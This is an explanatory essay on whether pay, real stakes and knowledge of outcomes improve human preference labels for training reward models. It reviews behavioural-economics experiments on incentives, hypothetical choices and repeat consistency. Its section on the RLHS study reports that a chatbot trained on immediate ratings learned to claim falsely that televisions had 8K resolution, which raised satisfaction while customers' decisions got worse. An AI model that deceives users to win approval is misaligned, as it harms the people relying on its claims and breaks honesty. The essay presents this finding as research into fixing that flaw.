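| Card selection, abstract | 30% | 19% | −4.8 points |
| Card selection, intuitive | 28% | 59% | +2.8 points |

Only the gain on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. Even with more than a month's income at stake, between 40% and 90% of answers were wrong. The experiment was large enough to rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 points on the two abstract tasks. On the intuitive versions, it could not rule out gains of up to 18 points for the base-rate task and 14 for the card task.

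Of the four, anchoring is the most similar to a labeller's bias towards longer answers, because in both cases something irrelevant affects the judgement. The students generated a number, either around 20 or around 80, from their own phone number and year of birth, so they could see that it was irrelevant. On a scale from 0 to 100, students with the high number gave estimates about 29 points higher than students with the low number when the bonus was small, and about 30 points higher when it was large.

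Experts had expected bonuses to improve performance much more. Enke and colleagues showed 68 forecasters how participants had performed without a bonus. The forecasters were researchers or Harvard students with some training in experimental economics. On average, they predicted that the small bonus would improve performance by 25% and the large one by another 25%. Most individual forecasts fell outside the range compatible with the data, and nine in ten of those were too optimistic.

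Students who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. Enke and colleagues conclude that these problems mostly require looking at them in the right way, which people can't easily do just by trying harder. The Cognitive Reflection Test is an exception because anyone who doubts the tempting answer can check it. If the ball costs 10 shillings, the bat costs 110 and the total is 120 instead of 110. Overconfidence may also help explain why extra time helped so little. The students rated their confidence on that test at 6.2 out of 7, although most of their answers were wrong.

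These results are strong evidence about how money affects errors caused by difficulty, but weaker evidence about errors caused by carelessness. Each student answered four questions in a laboratory and, even without a bonus, spent between a minute and a half and seven minutes on each, so they were evidently already trying. A labeller on the 400th comparison of the week may not be trying, and could respond to money quite differently. The comparison between no bonus and the small one is also weak evidence, because the unpaid questions always came first. Pooled across the five tasks in the table, students did about three points worse without a bonus, but either money or practice could explain the difference.

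Few developers could afford to match the large bonus. Paying $130 for every correct label in a set of 100,000 would cost up to $13 million.

### Tasks that respond to money

Camerer and Hogarth informally reviewed 74 studies that varied how much people earned for performing well, drawing on studies they knew of and those in four leading economics journals. The most common result was no change in average performance, but money did help in many tasks that depend on attention and persistence, such as memorising, clerical work and solving easy problems. Introducing a payment made a difference more often than increasing an existing one, which suggests that a developer should try a modest bonus before a large one.

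In one of these studies, Libby and Lipe showed people 28 checks that an auditor might look for in a company. Some participants earned a flat $2. Others earned 10 cents for every check they remembered, with an extra prize for the best five. The second group worked about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 checks instead of 9.8. But when participants only had to recognise the checks on a list, the money made almost no difference (16.3 against 15.8), because trying harder helps people search their memory but does little to help them recognise an item.

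Camerer and Hogarth also describe a broader review by Bonner, Young and Hastie, who found that money frequently helps with spotting typos, clerical work and enduring pain, but essentially never with problem-solving. *Physiological Predictors of Operator Performance*, a more recent study, reports that participants in an attention task responded faster and missed fewer signals when offered a reward.

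Much of the evidence that money improves performance concerns how much people produce. Jenkins and colleagues combined 47 studies from applied psychology, 41 of which measured output, mostly in clerical tasks. Most of these 41 found that people produced significantly more when they were paid more. Only six studies measured quality, and they found weak effects. Paying per comparison should therefore increase the number of comparisons people make, but there is little reason to expect it to improve their quality.

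Most of these experiments used volunteers, and Camerer and Hogarth warn against generalising from them to people less interested in the task, who may include crowd workers. In *Effects of experimental situation on group cooperation and individual performance*, crowd workers solved fewer problems in one of three word puzzles when their pay was fixed than when it depended on results, while students did equally well under both schemes.

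### Scatter and bias

Money affects the spread of people's answers more reliably than the average. Smith and Walker surveyed 31 experiments and found that higher rewards narrowed the spread in virtually all of them, and in several also moved the typical answer closer to what a rational person would do. Camerer and Hogarth attribute much of the narrower spread to a fall in extreme answers, which probably come from people who aren't thinking.

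In a separate experiment, reported in *Rewards, Experience and Decision Costs in First Price Auctions* (1993), Smith and Walker studied auctions in which people regularly bid more than theory predicts for someone who doesn't mind risk. They raised the payoffs to as much as 20 times the usual level, so that a bidder could earn up to $250. The bids became significantly less scattered, but the way people bid barely changed, and they continued to overbid.

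Less scatter in preference labels means fewer random choices, so a reward model can learn the true size of the gap between two answers from fewer labels. However, it doesn't correct errors that labellers share, and it can make them worse. Suppose a labeller who favours longer answers is judging pairs in which the shorter answer is better. When reading with care, they pick the longer answer 80% of the time. At an attention rate of 60%, they choose at random on the other 40% of pairs, so they pick the longer answer 68% of the time overall. A bonus that raised their attention rate to 100% would increase repeat agreement, but it would also raise the share of wrong labels from 68% to 80%.

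Pay can also lead people to set aside good advice. In another study from Camerer and Hogarth's review, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked participants to use students' grades to predict who had won honours. They supplied a simple formula that was right 70% of the time and warned that it was hard to beat. Unpaid participants mostly used it and got 66% right. Participants who earned 10 cents per correct prediction tended to abandon the formula for their own judgement, and got 63% right. The difference is small, but a large bonus might similarly tempt a labeller to set aside a written guide.

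### Very small bonuses

The best-known evidence that small bonuses can do harm is *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000). Gneezy and Rustichini gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 50 questions from a test similar to an IQ test. Everyone received 60 shekels for attending, about $17 at the time. One group of 40 earned nothing more, and the other three groups of 40 earned 0.1, 1 and 3 shekels respectively for each correct answer.

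The unpaid group averaged 28.4 correct answers. The group paid 0.1 shekels, or about three US cents, averaged 23.1, while the two better-paid groups averaged 34.7 and 34.1. Gneezy and Rustichini think that an offer of money changes how people understand the situation. Unpaid people do their best because someone has asked them to, but people who are offered money compare it with the effort, and three cents is too little to justify trying hard.

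Gneezy and Rustichini found the same pattern among pairs of teenagers who collected for charity door to door. Pairs with no commission collected an average of 239 shekels, compared with 154 for pairs on a 1% commission and 219 for pairs on 10%. People who set pay don't seem to foresee that a small payment can produce worse results than none. The researchers asked 53 other students to act as employers, who would earn a shekel for each question their worker got right. Of these, 46 chose to give the worker a tenth of it as a bonus, which led to a worse result than offering no bonus.

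The statistical evidence that a small bonus harms performance is weaker than the finding's fame suggests. In both experiments, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between no bonus and the small bonus nearly one time in ten. Much of the gap in the test scores also came from people who barely tried. Eight students on 0.1 shekels got nothing right, against four in the unpaid group. Among students with at least 16 correct answers, the averages were 33.1 without a bonus and 30.7 with the small one, a difference that could easily be chance. Ability mattered at least as much as pay. A reanalysis quoted by Decision Science News found that the largest gap between any two groups' medians was 13 answers, the same as the gap between the upper and lower quartiles of the group on 1 shekel.

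The finding hasn't replicated cleanly. *Does the size of rewards influence performance in cognitively demanding tasks?* (Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz, 2020) describes a German experiment by Pokorny that used the same task and paid students 0, 1, 5 or 50 euro cents per answer. Students paid the very low rate did better than those paid nothing or the high rate, so the smallest bonus produced the best result instead of the worst.

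Research on the wider idea that pay drives out people's own motivation is also mixed. According to The MIT Press Reader's *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*, Esteves-Sorenson and Broce reviewed more than 100 tests of pay for enjoyable tasks and found that the typical one had just 15 participants. After running their own version, they concluded that the effect is harder to produce than earlier work implied. However, the replication database FORRT lists a successful 2024 replication of a related finding about charitable giving. A token bonus might put off a volunteer who votes on chatbot answers for fun, but it seems less likely to put off a contractor who already thinks of the work as a job.

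### Very large bonuses

A bonus can also be large enough to make people nervous. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (2009) had 87 residents of a rural Indian town play six games of memory, ingenuity and dexterity. The top prize for each game was 4, 40 or 400 rupees, depending on the group. The largest was nearly as much as an average person in rural India spent in a month. Players offered the two smaller prizes reached the top level in 26% and 22% of their games, while those offered the largest did so in 6%.

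In a second experiment, Ariely and colleagues compared a task that needs only effort with one that needs thought. In four-minute rounds, 24 MIT students pressed two keys in alternation or searched grids of numbers for two that add up to ten. They could earn up to $30 for each task in one round and up to $300 in another. With more money at stake, they pressed the keys faster but solved fewer grids.

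Both experiments were small, with about 30 people per prize level in India. Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz ran a larger test in Denmark with 149 people, who spent ten minutes on the same number grids and ten on anagrams. Some participants earned 2 kroner per solution (about €0.26) and others 10. The researchers chose this fivefold gap because it was closer to what a manager might offer than a factor of 50 or 100, but still large enough to show an effect. They found no significant difference in performance, self-reported effort or enjoyment, though they had enough participants to detect an effect about half the size of the one in the MIT data. But the best-paid participant earned only €63, so the experiment is weak evidence about what happens at $300.

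The Nairobi experiment is a better test of stakes of that size, since its large bonus was also worth about a month's living costs. Performance did not decline significantly on any of its six tasks. But its students had plenty of time, while the Indian and American participants had a few minutes or a limited number of attempts. The harm may therefore depend on time pressure or physical skill. Studies of professional athletes often find that they do worse when more is at stake, and *Monkeys exhibit a paradoxical decrease in performance in high-stakes scenarios* reports the same for three rhesus monkeys in a difficult reaching task.

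Nobody is likely to offer a labeller a month's income for one comparison. The closest equivalent is probably a timed test that decides whether a labeller keeps a contract, and nerves could make a competent person fail it.

### Effort limits and skill limits in preference labelling

A task is effort-limited if people would do it better by trying harder, and skill-limited if they would need to know more to do it better. Camerer and Hogarth call the knowledge people bring to a task their cognitive capital, and argue that effort improves performance only when that knowledge suits the task. None of the experiments above used preference labels, so we can only classify particular kinds of comparison as effort-limited or skill-limited by analogy.

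How well labelers check whether an answer followed instructions depends mostly on how hard they try. If the user asked for a letter of under 150 words that mentions the broken boiler, anyone can count the words and check that the boiler is mentioned. The task resembles spotting typos, where money tends to help.

Some factual errors can be caught with more effort, but others take expertise. A bonus might persuade a labeller to look up the date of a treaty, but the labeller must first suspect that the date is wrong, and a layperson may see nothing to suspect in a specialised medical answer. Similarly, a patient labeller can run two programs and compare their output, but needs experience to notice a security hole that no test covers. In the effort model, training or hiring specialists raises the ceiling M, which a bonus cannot do. Providing experience can also cost less than raising pay. Camerer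 and Hogarth report that in Smith and Walker's auctions, one session of practice improved bidding about as much as multiplying the stakes by at least ten.

A bonus may help most when one answer is attractive but contains an error the labeller could find, such as an arithmetic slip in a fluent solution to a word problem. These comparisons resemble the Cognitive Reflection Test, the only task on which the Nairobi students clearly improved. With $130 at stake, their share of correct answers on that test still rose only from 38% to 48%.

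Effort and skill probably don't limit how well people judge tone in most cases. Someone who has read both letters to the landlord usually knows within seconds which one sounds better, and ten more minutes would add little. Money could ensure that the labeller reads both letters, but it would not improve their taste.

Enke and colleagues could pay people for being right because they chose questions with objectively correct answers. Many preference comparisons, such as judgements of tone, have no correct answer. Camerer and Hogarth found that money can still change what people do in such tasks. For example, people often give less away and take fewer risks when real money is at stake. But there is no standard for judging whether these changes are improvements.

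A developer without an answer key has to base the bonus on something else, such as agreement with other labellers. Under the effort model, labellers should then work harder at whatever earns the bonus. Someone who prefers the short, firm letter but expects most colleagues to choose the friendly one will earn more by choosing the friendly one. The larger the bonus, the more carefully they will think about what their colleagues will choose instead of which letter is better.

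## Hypothetical choices and choices with consequences

A bonus attaches an artificial consequence to a label. The tenant who asked for the letter to the landlord faces a real one, because the heating gets fixed or it doesn't. People call the labeller's choice hypothetical because it lacks this consequence, but the word covers three different conditions:

- **No payoff:** the labeller earns the same whether they choose A or B.
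- **An imagined user:** the labeller judges on behalf of a stranger and has to guess what that person wants.
- **An unknown outcome:** the labeller judges the advice before anyone has followed it.

Labellers usually work under all three conditions, but some can hold without the others. ChatGPT users who choose between two answers to their own question don't have to imagine anybody, but they still choose before they know whether the advice works. A labeller with a bonus for accuracy has a payoff but still has to imagine the user, and doesn't know what the tenant wanted or how the landlord replied.

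Economists have mostly studied the missing payoff, and mostly with gambles.

### Gambles for real and imaginary money

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave 212 people, mainly students, a list of ten choices between a safe gamble and a risky one. The safe gamble paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of winning the larger amount rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last, so the risky gamble became more attractive down the list. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would make four safe choices and then switch, so making more than four indicates a dislike of risk.

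Of these people, 130 filled in the list four times. They chose first with small sums of real money, then with hypothetical prizes 20, 50 or 90 times as large, then with real prizes of that larger size, and finally with the small sums again. In the real-money rounds, Holt and Laury drew one of the ten choices at random and paid out the result in cash.

| Size of large prizes | People | Safe choices, small real prizes | Safe choices, large imaginary prizes | Safe choices, large real prizes |
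|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 93 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 50 times | 19 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 18 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

People who imagined large prizes chose much as they had with small ones, but became far more cautious once the large prizes were real. In one group playing for real money, the safe gamble paid $180 or $144 and the risky one $346.50 or $9. Six of the 18 people in that group refused the risky gamble until it was certain to pay $346.50. Holt and Laury conclude that people can't imagine how they would behave with a lot at stake, and typically underestimate their caution.

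Practice probably explains little of the difference, although everyone who did both versions saw the hypothetical prizes first. Other participants saw only one version of the large prizes, and Holt and Laury found no sign in their choices that the order mattered. Caution also returned to about its original level when the prizes shrank again. The groups with the largest prizes were small, though.

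With smaller prizes, the difference mostly disappears. Beattie and Loomes found none in a 1997 experiment. In *To pay or not to pay* (2021), Brañas-Garza, Estepa-Mohedano and colleagues gave about 180 Spanish students a five-choice version of the list, with a top prize of €10. Students who played for real money made 2.85 safe choices on average, compared with 2.77 for those who played for nothing. They also visited parents at home in Honduras and Nigeria, where payment again made no difference to caution, consistency or the time people took.

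The largest comparison took place online in 2020, with 821 clients of a German bank, 244 professional investors and 415 students. Everyone did four standard risk tasks, including Holt and Laury's list, with prizes of tens of euros at most. Some people received a flat fee, while others could also win the outcome of one of their choices. In ten of the twelve comparisons (four tasks for each of the three groups), the average choice did not differ significantly. In the other two, the professionals and the students were slightly more cautious with real money on Holt and Laury's list. Real money had no clear effect on how long people thought about their choices, how many gave up, or how many contradicted themselves. When 213 of the students repeated the tasks six months later under the other form of payment, their average choices did not differ significantly.

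A realistic bonus for a preference label is between a few cents and a few dollars. At that scale, these experiments give little reason to expect people who are paid for their choices to report different tastes from people who aren't.

### Changed preferences and reduced noise

A payoff could affect choices in two ways, and most of this research tests only one of them. It could change which option people prefer, which moves the average choice, or it could help them make fewer mistakes in choosing the option they already prefer, which can leave the average almost unchanged.

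Holt and Laury's model of choice includes both possibilities. If U_A and U_B are the values a person places on the two gambles, then

P(chooses A) = U_A^(1/μ) / (U_A^(1/μ) + U_B^(1/μ))

where μ measures noise. With μ close to zero, the person nearly always takes the gamble they value more, and with a very large μ they choose at random. Dividing the top and bottom by U_A^(1/μ) turns this into the Bradley–Terry formula, with each option's score equal to ln(U)/μ.

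A payoff that reduces noise therefore stretches every score gap by the same factor. Halving μ doubles the gaps, so an 80/20 choice becomes 94/6, but A stays ahead of B. A payoff that changes the values themselves can put B ahead. Noise is the less serious problem for a reward model, because enough noisy labels still put the answers in the right order. If people report different preferences when their choices have no consequences, collecting more labels only adds evidence for the wrong order.

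In the gambles, large real prizes seem to have changed preferences. Holt and Laury reproduced most of the choices at all four levels of real prizes with a single value of the noise parameter μ, so they could explain the growing caution without assuming that noise fell.

Their evidence about noise is much weaker. Anyone who switches to the risky gamble and then returns to the safe one further down the list has probably made a mistake. Between 8% and 10% of people did this with imaginary prizes. When the prizes were real and 50 or 90 times the usual size, about 5.5% did, which is one person in a group of 19 and one in a group of 18. Practice may have mattered as much as money. Of the 212 participants, 28 switched back the first time they saw the small real prizes, but only 14 did the last time they saw the same prizes.

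Brañas-Garza and colleagues did not find that real money made choices more consistent. In Spain, 49 of the 60 students who played for real money made consistent choices, as did 53 of the 62 who played for no money.

These results don't fit well with Smith and Walker's survey, in which higher rewards narrowed the spread of people's answers in nearly every experiment. But Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, notes that researchers in the older experiments measured spread in different ways and rarely calculated a margin of error for the change, so some of the narrowing may be due to chance.

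Spread is also a poor measure of noise in choices between two options. Fitzgerald reanalysed an experiment in which people decided whether to buy yogurt, and found that hypothetical decisions varied less than real ones. But more people said yes when they didn't have to pay, and when nearly everyone says yes there is little variation, however carefully they decided. Preference labels have the same problem, since a labeller who always clicks the left-hand answer produces no spread. To find out whether a payoff reduces noise in labels, researchers would have to compare repeat agreement with and without it.

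### Where people overstate what they would do

Hypothetical answers are least reliable when people say how much they would pay for something. Fitzgerald cites two meta-analyses, one of which found that people overstate what they would really pay by 35%, and the other by 200%. Someone who would really pay $10 might therefore say anywhere from $13.50 to $30. The problem is especially severe for public goods such as environmental protection. An earlier review by Harrison and Rutström covered 35 studies of willingness to pay. All but two found a difference between real and hypothetical answers, though it was statistically significant in only 16.

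People who say yes to a hypothetical price don't have to pay it, and saying yes can make them look generous. Choices between gambles give them less opportunity to look generous, which may be why the two kinds of research get such different results.

An inflated price doesn't necessarily matter for preference labels, because a labeller who rates every answer 20 points too high still ranks them correctly, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gaps between scores. Inflation distorts the labels when it raises one answer's score more than the other's. For example, a labeller might pick the friendly letter to a landlord because it seems the decent thing to send, but send the firm one if their own flat had no heating. Nobody has tested this with preference labels, but people do give away more money in hypothetical choices than in real ones.

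### When equal averages hide a different preference

Most comparisons of real and hypothetical choices test whether the average changes. Fitzgerald objects that this is often the wrong test, because researchers usually want to know the effect of a treatment, such as a sustainability label on a food product. A missing payoff could change that effect without changing the average.

The argument needs one equation. Let D be 1 for people who receive the treatment and 0 for the rest, and let S be 1 if the choice is hypothetical and 0 if it is real. The outcome is

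Y = α + β₁D + β₂S + β₃(D × S) + error

The treatment changes the outcome by β₁ when choices are real and by β₁ + β₃ when they are hypothetical, so β₃ is the error from using hypothetical choices to measure the treatment's effect. The usual experiment instead measures the average effect of making the choice hypothetical, which equals β₂ plus β₃ times the share of people who received the treatment. This average can be zero even when β₃ is large.

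The equation suits preference labels well if D is the answer (0 for A, 1 for B) and Y is its rating. Suppose people with something at stake would rate A at 60 and B at 70, while people with nothing at stake would rate A at 70 and B at 60. The average rating is 65 in both groups, so an ordinary test would find no effect of stakes, even though the preference has reversed. A developer needs β₃ because a reward model learns from the gap between the answers.

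Fitzgerald went back to three experiments that had varied both a treatment and the stakes. In one, people divided €5 with a stranger, and the instructions presented the decision either as giving or as taking. In the yogurt experiment, some participants shopped in a virtual-reality supermarket. The last was the anchoring task from the Nairobi study by Enke and colleagues, without the students who had a chance at the very large bonus. Fitzgerald's 2024 working paper of the same title gives the estimates, shown here with 95% margins of error:

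| Experiment | Average effect of hypothetical stakes | Treatment | Change in the treatment's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing €5 | 9.3 points more given away (± 5.0) | "Give" instead of "take" wording | −9.5 points (± 10.1) |
| Yogurt | 18 points more likely to buy (± 8) | Virtual-reality shop | +5 points (± 16) |
| Anchoring | Estimates 6.0 points higher (± 4.6) | Anchor 60 points higher | +1.1 points (± 8.7) |

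The two columns of estimates clearly differ, which supports the argument that one can't substitute for the other. But none of the changes in the treatment's effect is statistically significant, and the average changed in all three experiments. So none of them is an example of the case Fitzgerald warns about most, in which the effect changes while the average stays the same.

Taylor (2013), in *Bias and brains*, found no significant difference in average caution between real and hypothetical gambles. But people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test took more risks when the gambles were hypothetical, and this relationship disappeared when the gambles were real. Taylor suggests that some people, especially the more able, treat a hypothetical choice as a puzzle to solve. A labeller could plausibly do the same, and look for the answer a test-setter would mark as correct instead of the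 one they would want to receive.

The working paper also describes a vaccination study by Campos-Mercade and colleagues. Offering a donation as an incentive lowered people's stated willingness to get vaccinated but made them more likely to actually do so, which means that relying on stated preferences would have led to dropping an incentive that worked.

The gamble studies don't rule out the possibility that labellers favour particular kinds of answer because their choices have no consequences for them. A developer could test this by comparing the choices of people who must use the answer they pick with those of people who won't use either answer.

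### Judging for an imagined user

Participants in gambling experiments at least choose for themselves, whereas a labeller who reads the prompt "write to my landlord about the heating" has to decide what sort of tenant wrote it. Another labeller may picture a different tenant.

People who judge search results have the same difficulty. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025) examined how judges described the intention behind each search query and what they expected a relevant text to contain. On one technical medical query, agreement between judges was close to chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.06. On a query about an airport near Paris, some judges wanted the distance or travel time from the city, while another wanted the airport's location. Some texts that the original judges had called irrelevant were perfectly relevant to a judge who understood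 the query differently.

Labellers can't solve this by trying harder, because the information isn't in the prompt. Suppose 60% of the tenants who send this request want the firm letter and 40% want the friendly one. A labeller who always picks the firm letter will match the individual tenant 60% of the time, which is the best anyone can do without more information. If each labeller instead pictures one particular tenant, and 60% of them picture one who wants the firm letter, their choices will match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

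The less accurate labellers nevertheless produce better training data. Their labels split 60/40, so the Bradley–Terry model fits a gap of 0.41, which correctly describes the tenants. Labellers who all choose the majority's favourite will agree perfectly, and a reward model trained on their labels will score the friendly letter as if almost nobody wanted it. The questions "Which answer would most users prefer?" and "Which would you prefer if you had asked this?" can therefore produce quite different reward models, even when the labellers are careful.

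A developer can reduce labellers' guessing by describing the user to them. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six people each read a description of a fictional user, a coding request and two answers, and chose the answer that served that user better. They were told that correctness was not the criterion. A description gives all the labellers the same person to imagine, but a real person of that kind might still disagree with them.

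### Asking the users themselves

Instead of paying labellers, developers can let users judge the answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT does when it shows two answers at once. Nobody seems to have published the most useful test, which would have users and paid labellers judge the same answers to the users' questions and then compare how well each group's choices predicted what the users thought later.

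The closest comparison is between the emotions that writers reported for their own posts and the emotions that outsiders read into them, in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025). The researchers concluded that the outsiders' labels had real limitations. They had removed outsiders who ignored the instructions, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They also suspected that some of the writers' own labels were spurious, but kept them because nobody can check what a writer really felt.

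A writer's emotions are probably harder for an outsider to judge than a chatbot's answers. A stranger can see whether a letter mentions a broken boiler, but not whether its author was angry or frightened. Paid labellers may therefore disagree with users about chatbot answers less than readers disagree with writers about the writers' emotions, and they may hardly disagree with users at all on questions with a factual answer.

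Users know what they meant by their own questions, but developers have less control over how carefully users choose between responses. *Users as Annotators* (2025) identifies this as the main drawback of labels from ChatGPT's side-by-side comparisons. A company can check paid labellers by giving them a question with a known answer or showing them the same pair twice. It can't do that with users, because they write their own questions and don't have to answer anything again. The paper instead proposes a statistical model that estimates the quality of each user's labels and filters out the worst.

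People are inconsistent even when they judge answers to their own questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who did this preferred the same answer only 68% of the time after three days.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

Even a careful user with something at stake can choose the worse answer, because an answer can make people expect a good result without producing one. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a simulated online shop.

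The foresight value of an answer is how well a person expects things to turn out, given what they believe after reading it. The hindsight value is how well things can be expected to turn out given the facts. A chatbot can raise the foresight value just by changing what the person believes.

A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but the shop has none. On Liang and colleagues' scale, buying the cheapest suitable set is worth 1, buying nothing is worth 0, and buying an unsuitable set is worth −1. An honest chatbot tells the customer that no set qualifies, so the customer buys nothing and gets 0. A dishonest chatbot claims that set A has 8K. If the customer is 90% sure that this is true, the expected value of buying it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The dishonest answer therefore looks better by 0.8 until the television arrives without 8K and the purchase turns out to be worth −1,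 one point less than buying nothing.

Liang and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to advise shoppers. A larger language model, playing a customer, compared pairs of conversations and chose the one with better service. For one version, it judged them right after the conversation and the decision, while for the other it first received some information about how the decision had turned out.

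The researchers then tested both chatbots on 200 people recruited through Prolific, 100 per chatbot. Each person received a shopping requirement and saw three products whose features were hidden. They asked the chatbot about the features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

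| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots about the same. Afterwards they preferred the second by more than a point on a five-point scale, a difference far too large to be due to chance. In Fitzgerald's equation, the timing of the question changed the gap between the answers by 1.1 points. Customers of the first chatbot would on average have done better to buy nothing, but a developer who collected only the earlier ratings would have concluded that the two were equally good.

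The only thing that changed between the two ratings was what participants knew. Payoffs don't explain the drop, because every participant earned a flat $1.10, nobody bought a real television, and participants didn't choose the shopping requirement themselves. Being asked twice doesn't explain it either, since ratings of the second chatbot barely changed.

This makes the experiment unusually good evidence about unknown outcomes, but the outcome people learned was a fact about the product, which the chatbot had either stated truthfully or not. A labeller who could look up the specifications beforehand would probably have given the better rating straight away. The experiment is therefore better evidence about advice that depends on checkable claims than about advice whose results depend on luck or other people.

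The training feedback also came from a language model instead of human labellers. Liang and colleagues compared the model's choices with those of people in ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each, and the model's choice matched the majority's in all ten. That is encouraging, but the true rate of agreement could still be around 70%. The claim that human feedback would have trained the same bad habits depends on the model choosing as people would, though the human ratings in the table are unaffected by this substitution.

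As training on immediate feedback continued, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while the value of their decisions fell below zero. In one example, a chatbot trained this way said that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on feedback given after the outcome raised both satisfaction and value.

Simulated outcomes worked well here because the researchers had a table of every product's true features. For the letter to the landlord, a developer would need a model of how landlords respond. Liang and colleagues argue that this model needn't be perfect, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. They are right about deception, but if the model wrongly predicts that landlords give in to threats, the developer will still train a chatbot to write threatening letters.

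### Which kind of hypothetical matters most

Of the three conditions, the unknown outcome has the strongest evidence of causing a problem, because it hid a large difference between two chatbots from raters who were paying enough attention to explain their ratings in writing. The imagined user probably matters a good deal when different people would want different answers to the same request, but the size of the effect will be unknown until somebody directly compares users with paid labellers. The missing payoff looks least important in itself, at least for sums a developer could afford.

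That last judgement relies heavily on gambles, which differ from labelling in ways that make a payoff look less useful than it may be. The odds and prizes are stated, so reading more carefully reveals little. A typical participant in the large online experiment finished in about 13 minutes, too soon to become very bored. Labellers have long answers to read and claims to check, and may have done hundreds already. A payoff could improve their work by making them try harder, as it does in proofreading and other attention tasks, even if it doesn't change what they prefer. Very high stakes did little to improve students' reasoning in Nairobi, but those students were already trying.

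How much the three conditions matter also depends on the prompt. For a poem, the outcome is mostly the experience of reading it, so a labeller who has read both poems knows nearly everything the user will know, apart from the user's taste. For code, the labeller can often run the program before choosing. Medical, legal and financial advice is the worst case. The user may not learn for months whether the advice was good, and the labeller will never learn, so the labeller can only judge how convincing it sounds.

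## Answering the same question again

People who choose twice between the same two gambles often choose differently the second time. Mosteller and Nogee reported this in 1951. In 1969 Tversky showed people ten pairs of gambles 20 times each, with other gambles in between. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) reports that a large fraction of Tversky's participants gave different answers to the same question.

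In most of these experiments, people gave the same answer again between 75% and 90% of the time. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) found rates of 81% and 76% in the two experiments in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, and cite an earlier experiment by Glöckner and Pachur with a rate of 79%. Hey (2001) found 90% in *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, but compared each round of choices only with the next one. The small retest of preference labels in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gave 68%.

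Gambles are much simpler than chatbot answers, but researchers can repeat them exactly and calculate what each one is worth. This makes them useful for studying why people reverse their choices, and whether practice makes the choices better or only more consistent.

### Three explanations

People may have a settled preference but reverse a choice because they misread a number or miscalculate. They should make fewer of these mistakes as they get used to the task. The economist Charles Plott proposed a related idea, that people discover their preferences through practice.

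They may also be nearly indifferent, so that nothing much hangs on which gamble they pick. Practice wouldn't change that.

People may also vary their answers on purpose. Someone torn between a safe gamble and a risky one might choose each some of the time to hedge.

| Explanation | Where people reverse | If the same question comes three times in a row | With practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | Mostly where the options are close in value | Few reversals | Fewer reversals |
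| Near indifference | Only where the options are almost equally good | Reversals possible | No change |
| Deliberate variation | Where each option has its own attraction | Many reversals | No change |

### Varying the answer on purpose

Agranov and Ortoleva asked 80 students in Los Angeles to choose between pairs of gambles. In one part of the experiment, they repeated questions far apart and without warning. In a later part, they asked the same question three times in a row and told students in the instructions that they would. The computer picked one round at random and paid out the gamble the student had chosen in it.

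When the repeats were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question, and 71% did even when the repeats came in a row. They took a median of seven seconds over a hard question the first time and two seconds for each repeat. Two seconds is about as long as it takes to move the mouse and click, so they can hardly have been thinking the question through again.

Nearly all the reversals were on four questions that the researchers had designed to have no obvious winner. One was a choice between an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens and a gamble that always paid between 32 and 56 tokens, with 20 tokens worth a dollar. On each of these questions, 39–51% of students gave mixed answers across three widely spaced repeats. When three answers aren't all the same, two of the three pairs disagree, so two answers from the same student matched 66–74% of the time on average, which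 is close to the rate for preference labels.

Other evidence suggests that the variation was deliberate. The students could sometimes pay a token to have the computer flip a coin for them, and 29% did so at least once. In a separate experiment with ten times as much money at stake, 13 of 26 students at Caltech varied their answers to a single question asked three times in a row. People also varied their answers to questions that didn't involve gambles. When the choice was between payments now and payments in two weeks, 34% did so, and when it was between ways of dividing money among three people, 42% did.

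Of the 52 students who gave different answers to a question repeated in a row and whose explanations the researchers could classify, 41 described doing it on purpose. These explanations are weaker evidence than the behaviour. The questionnaire asked students why they had chosen different options, and the experiments on choice blindness found that people readily give reasons for choices they never made. Telling students that a question would come three times may also have suggested to some that they were supposed to vary their answers.

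The finding matters most for how developers check preference labels. Repeating a question immediately is a poor test of attention, because a careful labeller may change the answer on purpose while a careless one repeats the last click. It is unknown whether labellers deliberately vary their answers in ordinary work. They have less reason to, since a fixed fee gives them no risk to hedge, but someone who likes both letters to the landlord might alternate out of fairness. The alternating answers would then correctly show that the gap between the letters is small.

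### How much indifference explains

Agranov and Ortoleva reject indifference as the main explanation for the reversals, because the gambles' closeness in value did not account for them. In one pair, the first gamble paid 17 or 18 tokens and the second always paid 17. The average difference was half a token, worth two and a half cents, yet only 6% of students ever changed their answer. In another pair, the average difference was 7.25 tokens, and 48% of students changed their answer.

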